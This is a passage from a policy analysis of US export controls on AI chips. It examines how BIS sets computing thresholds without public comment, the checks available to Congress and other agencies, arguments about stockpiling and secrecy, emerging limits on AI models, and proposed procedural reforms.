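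In March 2026, Senator Warren and several colleagues used the act against a different BIS rule, introducing *S.J. Res. 112* (2026) to cancel the one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule. The resolution reached the Senate calendar but apparently never became law, since BIS was able to extend the suspension in November.

The president can veto a disapproval, so the act is a weak check on a sitting administration. It works best just after a change of president. In early 2025, Congress could have disapproved the AI Diffusion Rule with President Trump's support. Leaving BIS to undo the rule let the agency keep the parts it wanted, including wider authority over foreign-made chips. A vote under the act covers the whole rule, so lawmakers cannot use it to change 12,000,000 TPP to another figure. They also do not have to give a technical reason for their vote.

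### Hearings and investigations

Hearings let lawmakers put technical criticism to officials in public. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026) describes several objections to the H200 rule that reached Congress or circulated around it. By his account, the rule's cap on Chinese sales would still let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. BIS had published no estimate of its own. Two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, doubted that anyone could verify the buyers' promises once the chips were in China.

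Officials can decline to address such points. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the license terms in February 2026 by telling Congress that Nvidia "must live with" them, but that statement does not explain the numbers.

ECRA also requires the Commerce Department to give confidential license information to a committee with jurisdiction when its chair or top minority member requests it. Lawmakers can use these requests to learn which Chinese companies received approvals. The public learned this when the House Foreign Affairs chairman, Brian Mast, released license records in November 2026.

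A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, brought more attention that month. After he resigned, the top Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with the company, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. As minority members, they could not issue subpoenas on their own. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described BIS's November rule on remote access as the first policy response to the scandal. If so, political pressure can speed up a rule, but it seems to have done little to improve BIS's explanation of the 12,000,000 limit.

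### Bills that would set chip limits by law

Several bills would have Congress make some of these decisions itself. According to Congress.wiki, a bill that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced in August 2025 would block any shipment of advanced chips to China unless the Commerce Department approved it after a security review and Congress then passed a joint resolution allowing it. Congress would have to vote often to keep the trade going, and would probably let it stop instead.

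The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American customers before selling to China and other countries of concern. It passed the Senate as part of the 2025 defense bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. BIS adopted a milder version in January 2026, requiring H200 exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders.

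The AI OVERWATCH Act has gone further. Mast introduced it, and his committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026, a week after the H200 rule came out. Khawam describes how that version would have worked:

- **H200-class chips:** The Commerce Department would notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a license for China or another country of concern. Congress could block the sale with a joint resolution.
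- **More powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line:** The department would have to deny every license.
- **New chips designed to fit the rules:** The department would also have to deny licenses for chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 that reached the processing thresholds for the H200 class. This would stop Nvidia from repeating its H20 strategy.
- **Changes to the thresholds:** The numbers would stay fixed for at least 24 months after the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. Later changes would need approval from several agencies, consultation with Congress and a finding that they would not harm national security.

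The notice period comes from the law on arms sales. Lawmakers have introduced about 300 resolutions to block sales under that law, and none has succeeded. Khawam thinks the more useful oversight happens earlier, when the State Department informally shows a proposed sale to committee staff, who can ask for classified briefings and raise objections. The same practice for chips could help Congress examine buyers and their plans, but it would help less in judging whether the threshold is set correctly.

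White House AI adviser David Sacks endorsed a post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority. That objection is more political than legal, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and presidents control exports mostly under laws that Congress passed.

The bill was close to passing in early December. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defense bill passed by the House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. On December 3, Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott signaled support for adding a group of chip bills to the final package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed,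 and that the AI OVERWATCH Act would now bar Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months. Congress had not passed the package by December 5, and negotiators had removed the GAIN AI Act at a similar stage a year earlier.

A threshold in a statute would have more democratic authority than one from BIS, but not necessarily a better technical basis. Congress does not have to take comments or publish its calculations, and a court cannot strike down a law because the number in it is arbitrary. Mistakes would also take longer to correct. BIS took about a year to remove the limit on links between chips that Nvidia had avoided with the A800, and the January bill would have kept its thresholds unchanged for at least twice as long.

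### White House review and the missing analyses

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to submit significant rules to the White House budget office for review before issuing them. The order exempts most rules on military and foreign affairs, but not rules on exporting non-defense goods, so BIS cannot avoid this review just by calling chips a matter of foreign policy.

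The White House budget office decides which rules are significant. For those, an agency explains the need for the rule and assesses its costs and benefits, and other departments can object. If the rule is likely to have large economic effects, the agency must also compare it with reasonable alternatives, which for a chip rule could include a higher or lower threshold. Reviewers could ask BIS why it chose a threshold of 4,800 instead of 6,000. Few other checks could examine a number before it becomes law. But the reviewers are mainly economists and policy staff, and the executive order gives outsiders no right to sue if the analysis is poor. When BIS publishes no calculation, the public can't tell whether the White House saw one.

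The White House also decides how independent the review is. The National Security Council, which is part of the president's staff, helped direct the November 2026 rule, so a budget office reviewer would have had to question a policy the White House already backed.

A small-business analysis would have given outsiders more information. When the Regulatory Flexibility Act applies, an agency must describe significant alternatives that would reduce the burden on small companies and explain in its final analysis why it rejected them. BIS did not do this analysis for its chip rules, where it relied on section 1762, or for its 2020 rule on classified evidence, where it relied on good cause.

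### Other departments and the vote on licenses

ECRA also gives other departments a role in writing the control list. Under the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, the purposes of this process include reviewing and approving the criteria for adding or removing items. Defense and Energy Department engineers know more than BIS does about weapons and supercomputers, so they could use the process to challenge a weak threshold. But their exchanges are usually confidential, and BIS rarely describes disagreements in a rule's preamble.

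The departments have a more formal role in licensing. State, Defense and Energy officials can review applications, and disputes go to an Operating Committee. Its chair, from the Commerce Department, normally decides, but the other departments can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president. Congress allowed the committee to decide by majority vote in cases about jet engine technology, commercial communications satellites, and "emerging or foundational technology".

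AI chips seem to belong in the last group, but BIS has not used section 1758, ECRA's process for emerging technologies, to control them. That choice may have left the Commerce chair to make the first decision on disputed chip licenses. A vote would help the Defense Department stop a sale it considered dangerous, but it would not test the threshold, because the officials start from the published limits and ask whether a particular buyer should get the chips.

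### Advisory committees and audits

BIS's technical advisory committees, which helped it develop TPP, come closest to providing the missing technical review. Federal law lets them close sessions on classified information or trade secrets, so companies can discuss unannounced products.

Many advisory committee members work for companies that have money at stake, and they may keep quiet about a gap like the one Nvidia used for the A800. Outside researchers cannot point out such a gap if BIS discusses the proposal only in a closed session. H.R. 8284, a bill in the House, would set up committees by subject, including one for semiconductors and AI. These committees might bring in more relevant experts, though BIS could still ignore their advice.

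Auditors are more independent, but their reviews usually come late. GAO's December 2024 audit of the chip rules dealt mainly with how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented them and how companies coped with them. BIS also sends Congress yearly figures on its work. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2022 includes license processing and additions to the Entity List, which measure how busy the agency was but not whether its limits were sensible.

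GAO and the Commerce Department's inspector general can obtain agency records, including classified ones, and interview the officials who set a limit. If a committee asked GAO to examine the 21,000 limit, its auditors could check whether BIS had calculated it or rounded up from the performance of AMD's MI325X. BIS would not have to accept either office's recommendations.

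## The case for and against setting thresholds without prior comment

Without public comment, few checks test a chip threshold before it takes effect, so it matters a great deal whether BIS has good reasons for skipping comment. Defenders of the exemption say that advance notice would expose intelligence, disrupt talks with allies, make the rules lag behind the technology, and let Chinese buyers stockpile chips. The stockpiling argument has the best evidence, but that evidence supports acting quickly more than withholding the criteria from the public.

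### Stockpiling before a restriction

When a rule is proposed for comment, buyers learn which products may soon be restricted and have at least the comment period to stockpile them. The best-documented case involves high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which BIS restricted in December 2024. Huawei, Baidu and several Chinese startups were stockpiling Samsung's HBM in the summer of 2024 because they expected new controls, according to TechNode's *Huawei and Baidu stockpile Samsung HBM chips as US export restrictions loom* (2024), which summarizes a Reuters story. China provided about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

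Chinese firms were stockpiling high-end Samsung chips before anyone had proposed a rule. Dawn's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* reports that sources had told Reuters a coming package would limit high-bandwidth memory (HBM), though Reuters could not learn the details. The story ran in early August, almost four months before BIS released the rule, so the leak gave buyers more warning than a 60-day comment period would have. A formal proposal might still have caused a bigger rush, because buyers would have known exactly which memory BIS planned to restrict.

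China's customs figures add little evidence about stockpiling. *Tech war* (Deng, 2024) links stockpiling to a 14.5 percent rise in the number of chips China imported in the first seven months of 2024, to 308.1 billion. These chips were worth about $212 billion, or an average of 69 cents each. Their total value rose by only 11.5 percent, so the average price fell. Cheap chips for phones, cars and appliances evidently make up most of the count, so a rush to buy AI memory could go unnoticed in the total.

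By October 2023, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and others had ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024, according to Fortune's *Nvidia shares fall* (2023). BIS released its new thresholds on October 17 and set them to take effect a month later, which gave Nvidia a reason to ship early. But on October 24 Nvidia said the government had told it that the requirements applied to its products immediately. If the orders were delivered evenly over a year, two more months of sales would have come to roughly $800 million.

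BIS could use the same method to prevent stockpiling while it takes comments on a permanent threshold. It could tell the main supplier to stop shipping, or issue a temporary rule that expires after six months. This works best when one American company makes most of the product, so it would have been harder with HBM. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, lists only three major HBM makers, two of them South Korean. BIS probably lacked authority over much of the South Korean output until the December 2024 rule took effect.

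The Netherlands published its own controls on chipmaking machines on June 30, 2023, two months before they took effect on September 1. China's share of machine sales by the Dutch manufacturer ASML rose from 24 percent in the second quarter to 46 percent in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling orders from 2022 or earlier, so the notice may have changed delivery dates more than the total China bought.

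BIS has not always treated notice as dangerous. In January 2025 it gave exporters four months to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The remaining provisions were not due to take effect until January 2026, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

Stockpiling is also a poor reason for skipping comment on the data center control of November 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that the control covers later changes in how a data center uses its chips, and existing services have 90 days to obtain a license. An operator that bought chips early would therefore have gained little. The rule was also not much of a surprise, because The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had described it before the release, citing two people familiar with the process. The stockpiling argument applies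 better to the new license requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

### Intelligence and talks with allies

Outsiders can't easily test the claim that a threshold rests on classified intelligence. The claim is plausible in general, and the Second Circuit accepted a version of it in *Rajah*. But intelligence mostly concerns what a foreign buyer would do with a chip. Setting a threshold also requires judging how much a given limit would hinder the buyer. That judgment is largely about engineering, such as how many chips a training run needs, how long it takes and how much worse the next-best product is.

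BIS could publish the technical basis for a threshold and withhold the intelligence behind it. This would fail if the threshold itself revealed some of that intelligence, for example by matching the exact needs of one weapons program. That is probably rare for chip thresholds, which are close to the specifications of commercial products.

Secrecy is more useful when officials choose which countries a rule covers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, in the November 2026 rule, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that the five added countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. A full account of that risk might reveal an informant or warn a smuggler. But newspapers had already published some of the evidence. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, described the Commerce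 Department as "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips.

The argument about allies is stronger than the public record can show. Japan and the Netherlands make chipmaking machines that China cannot easily replace, and US controls are much weaker if those governments do not join. They may be willing to discuss their companies' sales only in private. This supports something like the near-automatic exemption for export rules that Migala, the State Department lawyer, proposes.

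Private talks with other governments do not always require the United States to issue a rule without prior comment. In 2015, it published a proposed rule on intrusion software after negotiating the underlying text abroad, and the comments led to a better version. In October 2022, by contrast, it imposed chip controls before reaching an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands the following January.

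Diplomacy may also have affected the timing of the November 2026 rule. BIS released it as President Trump was leaving for Asia, and it took effect on November 19, the day he was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Straits Times noted that Trump often makes threats over technology, or acts on them, before such meetings. If he wanted leverage, a proposed rule might have worked as well, since he could have offered to withdraw it. A restriction in force is a more credible threat, but companies bear its costs while the two governments bargain.

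### The pace of chip design

Nvidia announced the A800, a redesigned chip, a month after the October 2022 rule, and officials have worried about falling behind such redesigns ever since. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told a defense forum that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in order to enable AI, she would control the new chip the next day. The Commerce Department could not act that quickly if it first had to propose each change for public comment.

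BIS has been slow to act even without having to take comments. The government took about 18 months from the October 2023 limits to restrict the H20, and far longer to restrict rented computing. When BIS did restrict rented computing, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, praised it for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Johnson quotes the American Action Forum, a policy institute, as saying that agencies often reserve interim final rules for "emergencies and other times of need", but a gap that BIS had known about for years is hard to describe that way.

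The time needed to answer comments is a better argument for skipping prior comment than the time needed to collect them. After comments on the October 2022 rule closed, BIS took eight and a half months to publish its replies to 43 of them. Under ordinary notice and comment, the first general chip controls would have had to wait for those replies, and BIS could have relied only on its letters to individual companies in the meantime. Such a delay is a serious problem for a first restriction, but a much smaller one for a revision to limits already in force.

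Defenders can also say that officials understood the subject better than most commenters would have. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls the 2022 controls "a bold act of bureaucratic foresight" because BIS issued them a month before ChatGPT made the importance of AI obvious. This is a fair defense of controlling AI chips at all, but a weaker defense of the particular limit on links between chips.

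### Mistakes and private access

The Semiconductor Industry Association and individual chip companies have complained that BIS makes major changes without useful advice from the people who must apply them. One serious kind of mistake is an unintended gap in the law, and the AI Diffusion Rule produced one that lasted more than a year.

From November 2023, exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever the company was operating. This covered, for instance, a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia. In January 2025 BIS moved the license requirement for certain advanced chips into a section of the regulations it was rewriting for the AI Diffusion Rule. After BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had survived (Holland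 & Knight, 2026). BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it had, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). Until then, exporters had some reason to doubt whether the law still restricted sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, which were among the sales that worried BIS most.

Public comment on the original rule might not have revealed this problem, because it appeared only when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, but comment on the decision to stop would probably have revealed it immediately. The episode is therefore better evidence for consulting the public about reversals than about new thresholds.

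Speed also makes rules harder to read. The November 2026 rule ran to 132 pages, and BIS filed it for public inspection three days before it took effect. Johnson, who covers cybersecurity and the federal government, described the new restrictions as applying to data centers in arms-embargoed countries, but they apply to any data center, wherever it is, that supplies enough computing power to companies based in those countries. A small cloud company might make the same mistake, though a large exporter's lawyers would not.

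Defenders can reply that BIS still receives comments after it issues a rule and fixes what it can, as it did in 2023. They can add that early comment doesn't guarantee that problems are caught, since nobody who commented on the first rule seems to have pointed out the gap that Nvidia used for the A800. Both points are true, but the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (1995) gives a reason to expect less from late comments. Fewer people comment on a rule that has already been issued because they think the agency is less willing to change it.

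When BIS skips public comment, companies with contacts in Washington can still give the agency their views. Morrison Foerster told clients to consider raising concerns about the November 2026 rule with BIS "directly or through trade associations and other intermediaries", or through the public comment process. This is ordinary legal advice, and BIS may learn a lot from such conversations. But a university researcher who knows how well AI models train over slow links is unlikely to get a meeting, and can't rebut what a chip company said in one.

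Companies would probably dominate a public comment period too, as they seem to have done in 2022. But public comments leave a record that competitors or researchers can check against the rule that follows.

### Reversals and costs abroad

The exemption covers removing controls as well as creating them. In the eight months from May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, suspended the Affiliates Rule and relaxed its policy on the H200, all without inviting comment on the changes.

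Writing for the Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University, Jones and Sarinsky (2025) argue in *Preventing Public Participation* that repeals need public comment as much as new rules do. They discuss agencies that claim good cause to repeal rules without comment because they now consider those rules unlawful. Comments can still be useful in such cases, they say, because commenters may raise legal points the agency has missed. The same reasoning applies to security. People who thought the H200 too dangerous to sell in 2025 might have pointed out risks in 2026 that the agency had missed.

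The change of president justified repealing the AI Diffusion Rule quickly, but not leaving the repeal unexplained. Voters had chosen a new president, and presidents need to be able to change foreign policy. If BIS had needed to propose the repeal and answer comments on it, the quotas might have bound companies through most of 2025, which would have dismayed the same companies that had complained about secrecy in January. But BIS could have dropped the quotas in May and explained within a few weeks why the danger it had described in January no longer called for them.

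Foreign companies and governments bear many of the costs and have the least say. On November 17, 2026, two days before the license requirement took effect, two Singaporean ministries said they were still studying its details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that the government was in contact with US authorities to review the measure and insisted that it did not condone companies using Singapore to break other countries' laws. American officials may have warned Singapore privately, but neither statement suggests that the two governments had settled much in advance.

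The burden also falls unevenly within those countries. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or parent, provided the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company in Singapore may therefore avoid a license that its local competitor needs.

A common reply is that a US agency's first duty is to US security, and that foreign governments can use diplomacy. That is a reasonable answer for Singapore's ministries, but it is less helpful to a Malaysian data center company whose government may have other priorities in Washington. The APA lets "interested persons" comment and does not limit the phrase to Americans, so an ordinary proposed rule would have let that company submit evidence before it had to comply.

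### From chip limits to limits on AI models

Anyone can calculate from a chip's data sheet whether it exceeds 4,800 TPP, so the public can at least see what BIS has decided and work out which products it meant to cover. A limit on the computing used to train an AI model is harder to check, because only the developer knows the amount for certain. Outsiders could only estimate whether a model had crossed the 10^26 threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. A limit on what a model can do is even harder to check, because the result depends on which tasks the testers chose, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and where they set the pass mark.

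The federal government began to move toward limits of this kind in 2026. In an executive order of June 2, President Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Security agencies could get early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. The order gives the government no power to approve or block a release (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). It also creates classified benchmarks for advanced models (Mullick, 2026, *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks*).

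By October, the administration had an unreleased framework for AI models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. He writes that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. A company outside the framework could not tell whether its next model would be covered. By contrast, BIS has always included the numerical thresholds in its published chip rules.

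| Action | What sets the limit | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights control, January 2025 to November 2026 | 10^26 training operations | Interim final rule under section 1762, with comments afterwards |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Classified benchmarks | Presidential order and voluntary cooperation; no comment period |
| Administration's framework, October 2026 | Unpublished | No published rule |
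| Commerce order affecting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Two named models | Order to one company; no comment period |

None of the three 2026 actions went through notice and comment, and each could avoid it without using section 1762. Courts do not treat the president as an agency under the APA. A voluntary framework is usually a statement of policy, which the APA exempts from notice and comment, and an order to one company is not a general rule. The lack of comment matters less while cooperation is optional, but a company may treat the framework as binding if it expects that declining would hurt its government contracts or export licenses.

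The procedure for a compulsory limit would depend on the law that authorized it. The government would have to take public comments under section 1758 of ECRA or under the Defense Production Act, which BIS used for its 2024 reporting proposal. Under ECRA's general powers, it could immediately bring back a control on model weights, with a new threshold, without first proposing the rule.

Putting a classified test score in such a rule would conflict with BIS's duty to publish general rules, since exporters cannot obey a limit they are not allowed to read. BIS could more easily send individual developers letters saying that particular models need a license. These "is-informed" letters are therefore probably the chip precedent most likely to spread to AI models, and they give the public even less information and opportunity to comment than an interim final rule does.

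The case for secrecy is stronger for model tests than for chips. If the government published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass or fail them, and some questions about weapons would themselves be dangerous. But outsiders also have more trouble noticing mistakes in model tests. Suppose a test has 50 tasks and officials restrict any model that completes at least 30. A model that completes such tasks 55 percent of the time would average 27.5, but it would still reach 30 by luck more than one time in four. The developer could contest the result only if it knew how many tasks there were and whether the testers had run them more than once.

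Officials could publish those details, the general subjects of the test, the pass mark and the scores of models already on sale without revealing any of the questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues of AI more widely that the public should not have to accept high-stakes results on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence."

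### Reforms that would keep some secrets

Most of the reforms on offer would leave BIS free to act first. The table compares them with the four arguments for secrecy.

| Reform | Stockpiling | Intelligence | Allied talks | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the exemptions, but keep exceptions for emergencies and classified matters | Met case by case | Met | Met only for classified talks | Met only in emergencies |
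| Make unfinished interim rules expire | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Publish an unclassified technical basis | Met, if it comes out with the rule | Mostly met | Met | Mostly met |
| Require answers to late comments | Met | Met, if replies can omit secrets | Met | Met, with enough staff |
| Have cleared outside experts review thresholds | Met | Met | Met, if allies agree to share | Met only with a short deadline |

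In 1973 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, recommended that Congress replace the APA's exemption for military and foreign affairs functions with a narrower one for matters that an executive order required the government to keep secret. In a statement on proposed changes to the APA, the Conference favored limiting or ending the exemption "provided that appropriate safeguards can be retained". Congress left the exemption in place.

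That proposal alone would barely affect chip rules, because section 1762 of ECRA exempts them separately. Congress would have to amend that section too. BIS could then still issue a first restriction immediately by claiming good cause, but it would have to publish its reasons, and it would struggle to justify skipping comment on a rule like the one on the H200. Donohue, who favors a narrower exemption, might welcome this change, but Migala presumably would not. The main risk is that a judge who disagreed about the urgency could delay a control by suspending it during the lawsuit.

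The Administrative Conference of the United States accepts in its later work that some rules will bind before anyone comments. In 1995 it advised agencies to consider promising to act within a fixed time on comments received after a rule is issued, or giving the rule an end date, and it suggested the same for rules on military and foreign affairs. Its *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024), which grew out of law professor Mark Squillace's report *Best Practices for Agency Use of the Good Cause Exemption for Rulemaking* (2024), goes further. It recommends that agencies follow each interim rule with a new final rule that answers all significant comments, explain whom they consulted beforehand, and disclose private conversations about the rule that occur during any outreach after its release.

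That recommendation covers good-cause rules, so it does not strictly apply to BIS, but it is a useful standard. BIS has done the easy parts by labeling and dating its interim rules and by allowing 60 days for comment in November 2026. It has not finished its chip rules in the way the conference describes, and it says little about private conversations.

Other agencies have a practical reason to finalize rules they issued without prior comment. Courts are less likely to strike down such a rule if the agency takes comments afterwards and then issues a new final rule, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (Coghlan, 2025). BIS doesn't need that protection, so Congress would have to give it another reason to finalize its rules.

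The obvious safeguard is an expiry date for rules issued without prior comment. With an 18-month limit, the AI Diffusion Rule would have lapsed in July 2026, four months before BIS formally removed it. The October 2023 thresholds would have lapsed in May 2025, and BIS was still reading the comments on them five months earlier. If BIS had missed the deadline, the A800 might have become legal to export again because of a paperwork backlog, and Chinese buyers could have delayed purchases until the expiry date. Congress could reduce this risk by allowing BIS one extension if it publishes its reasons, or by making only rules that loosen controls expire automatically.

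A duty to answer comments within a year is safer, because the rule stays in force even if BIS misses the deadline. BIS met that standard with its first chip rule. The duty would also require BIS to address the arguments commenters make, which it did not do in 2023 when it dismissed the legal challenge in one sentence. The duty would be hard to enforce without court review, though Congress could at least question BIS about a specific missed deadline.

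The technical basis could be short. For each threshold, BIS would list the products just above and below it, estimate how much longer or more expensive a standard training run would be with the best uncontrolled chip, and say which other values it had considered. Writing a few pages of this in October 2022 would have forced officials to compare chips with fast and slow interconnects. The analysis could help designers decide where to aim their next product, but they can already do that from the threshold itself, and Nvidia has done so very quickly.

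It also matters which office wrote a rule. In June 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States (2026) adopted recommendations on how agencies communicate with each other about rules outside the formal White House review, partly to make the process more transparent. They are relevant to cases such as the November 2026 rule, whose text came from the Treasury and the National Security Council. If the office that chose the 12,000,000 limit had to sign the technical basis for it, commenters would know whose reasoning they were answering.

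Outside experts with security clearances could review the classified evidence that the public can't see. As a precedent, the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to consult a panel of cleared outsiders, including technical experts, since 2015. A similar panel for AI thresholds might get two weeks to read the classified case for a threshold and publish a one-page opinion on whether the evidence supports it. Unlike many members of BIS's advisory committees, the panel's members could have no stake in chip sales, and someone other than the agency under review would have to pick them.

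Such a panel would be of modest use for chips, because the government could answer most questions by publishing a calculation. For AI models, it may be the only independent check available, since the government has good reasons never to publish the test. But few people understand frontier models, hold a clearance and work for neither a developer nor a security agency, and a panel that always agreed with the government would soon lose credibility.
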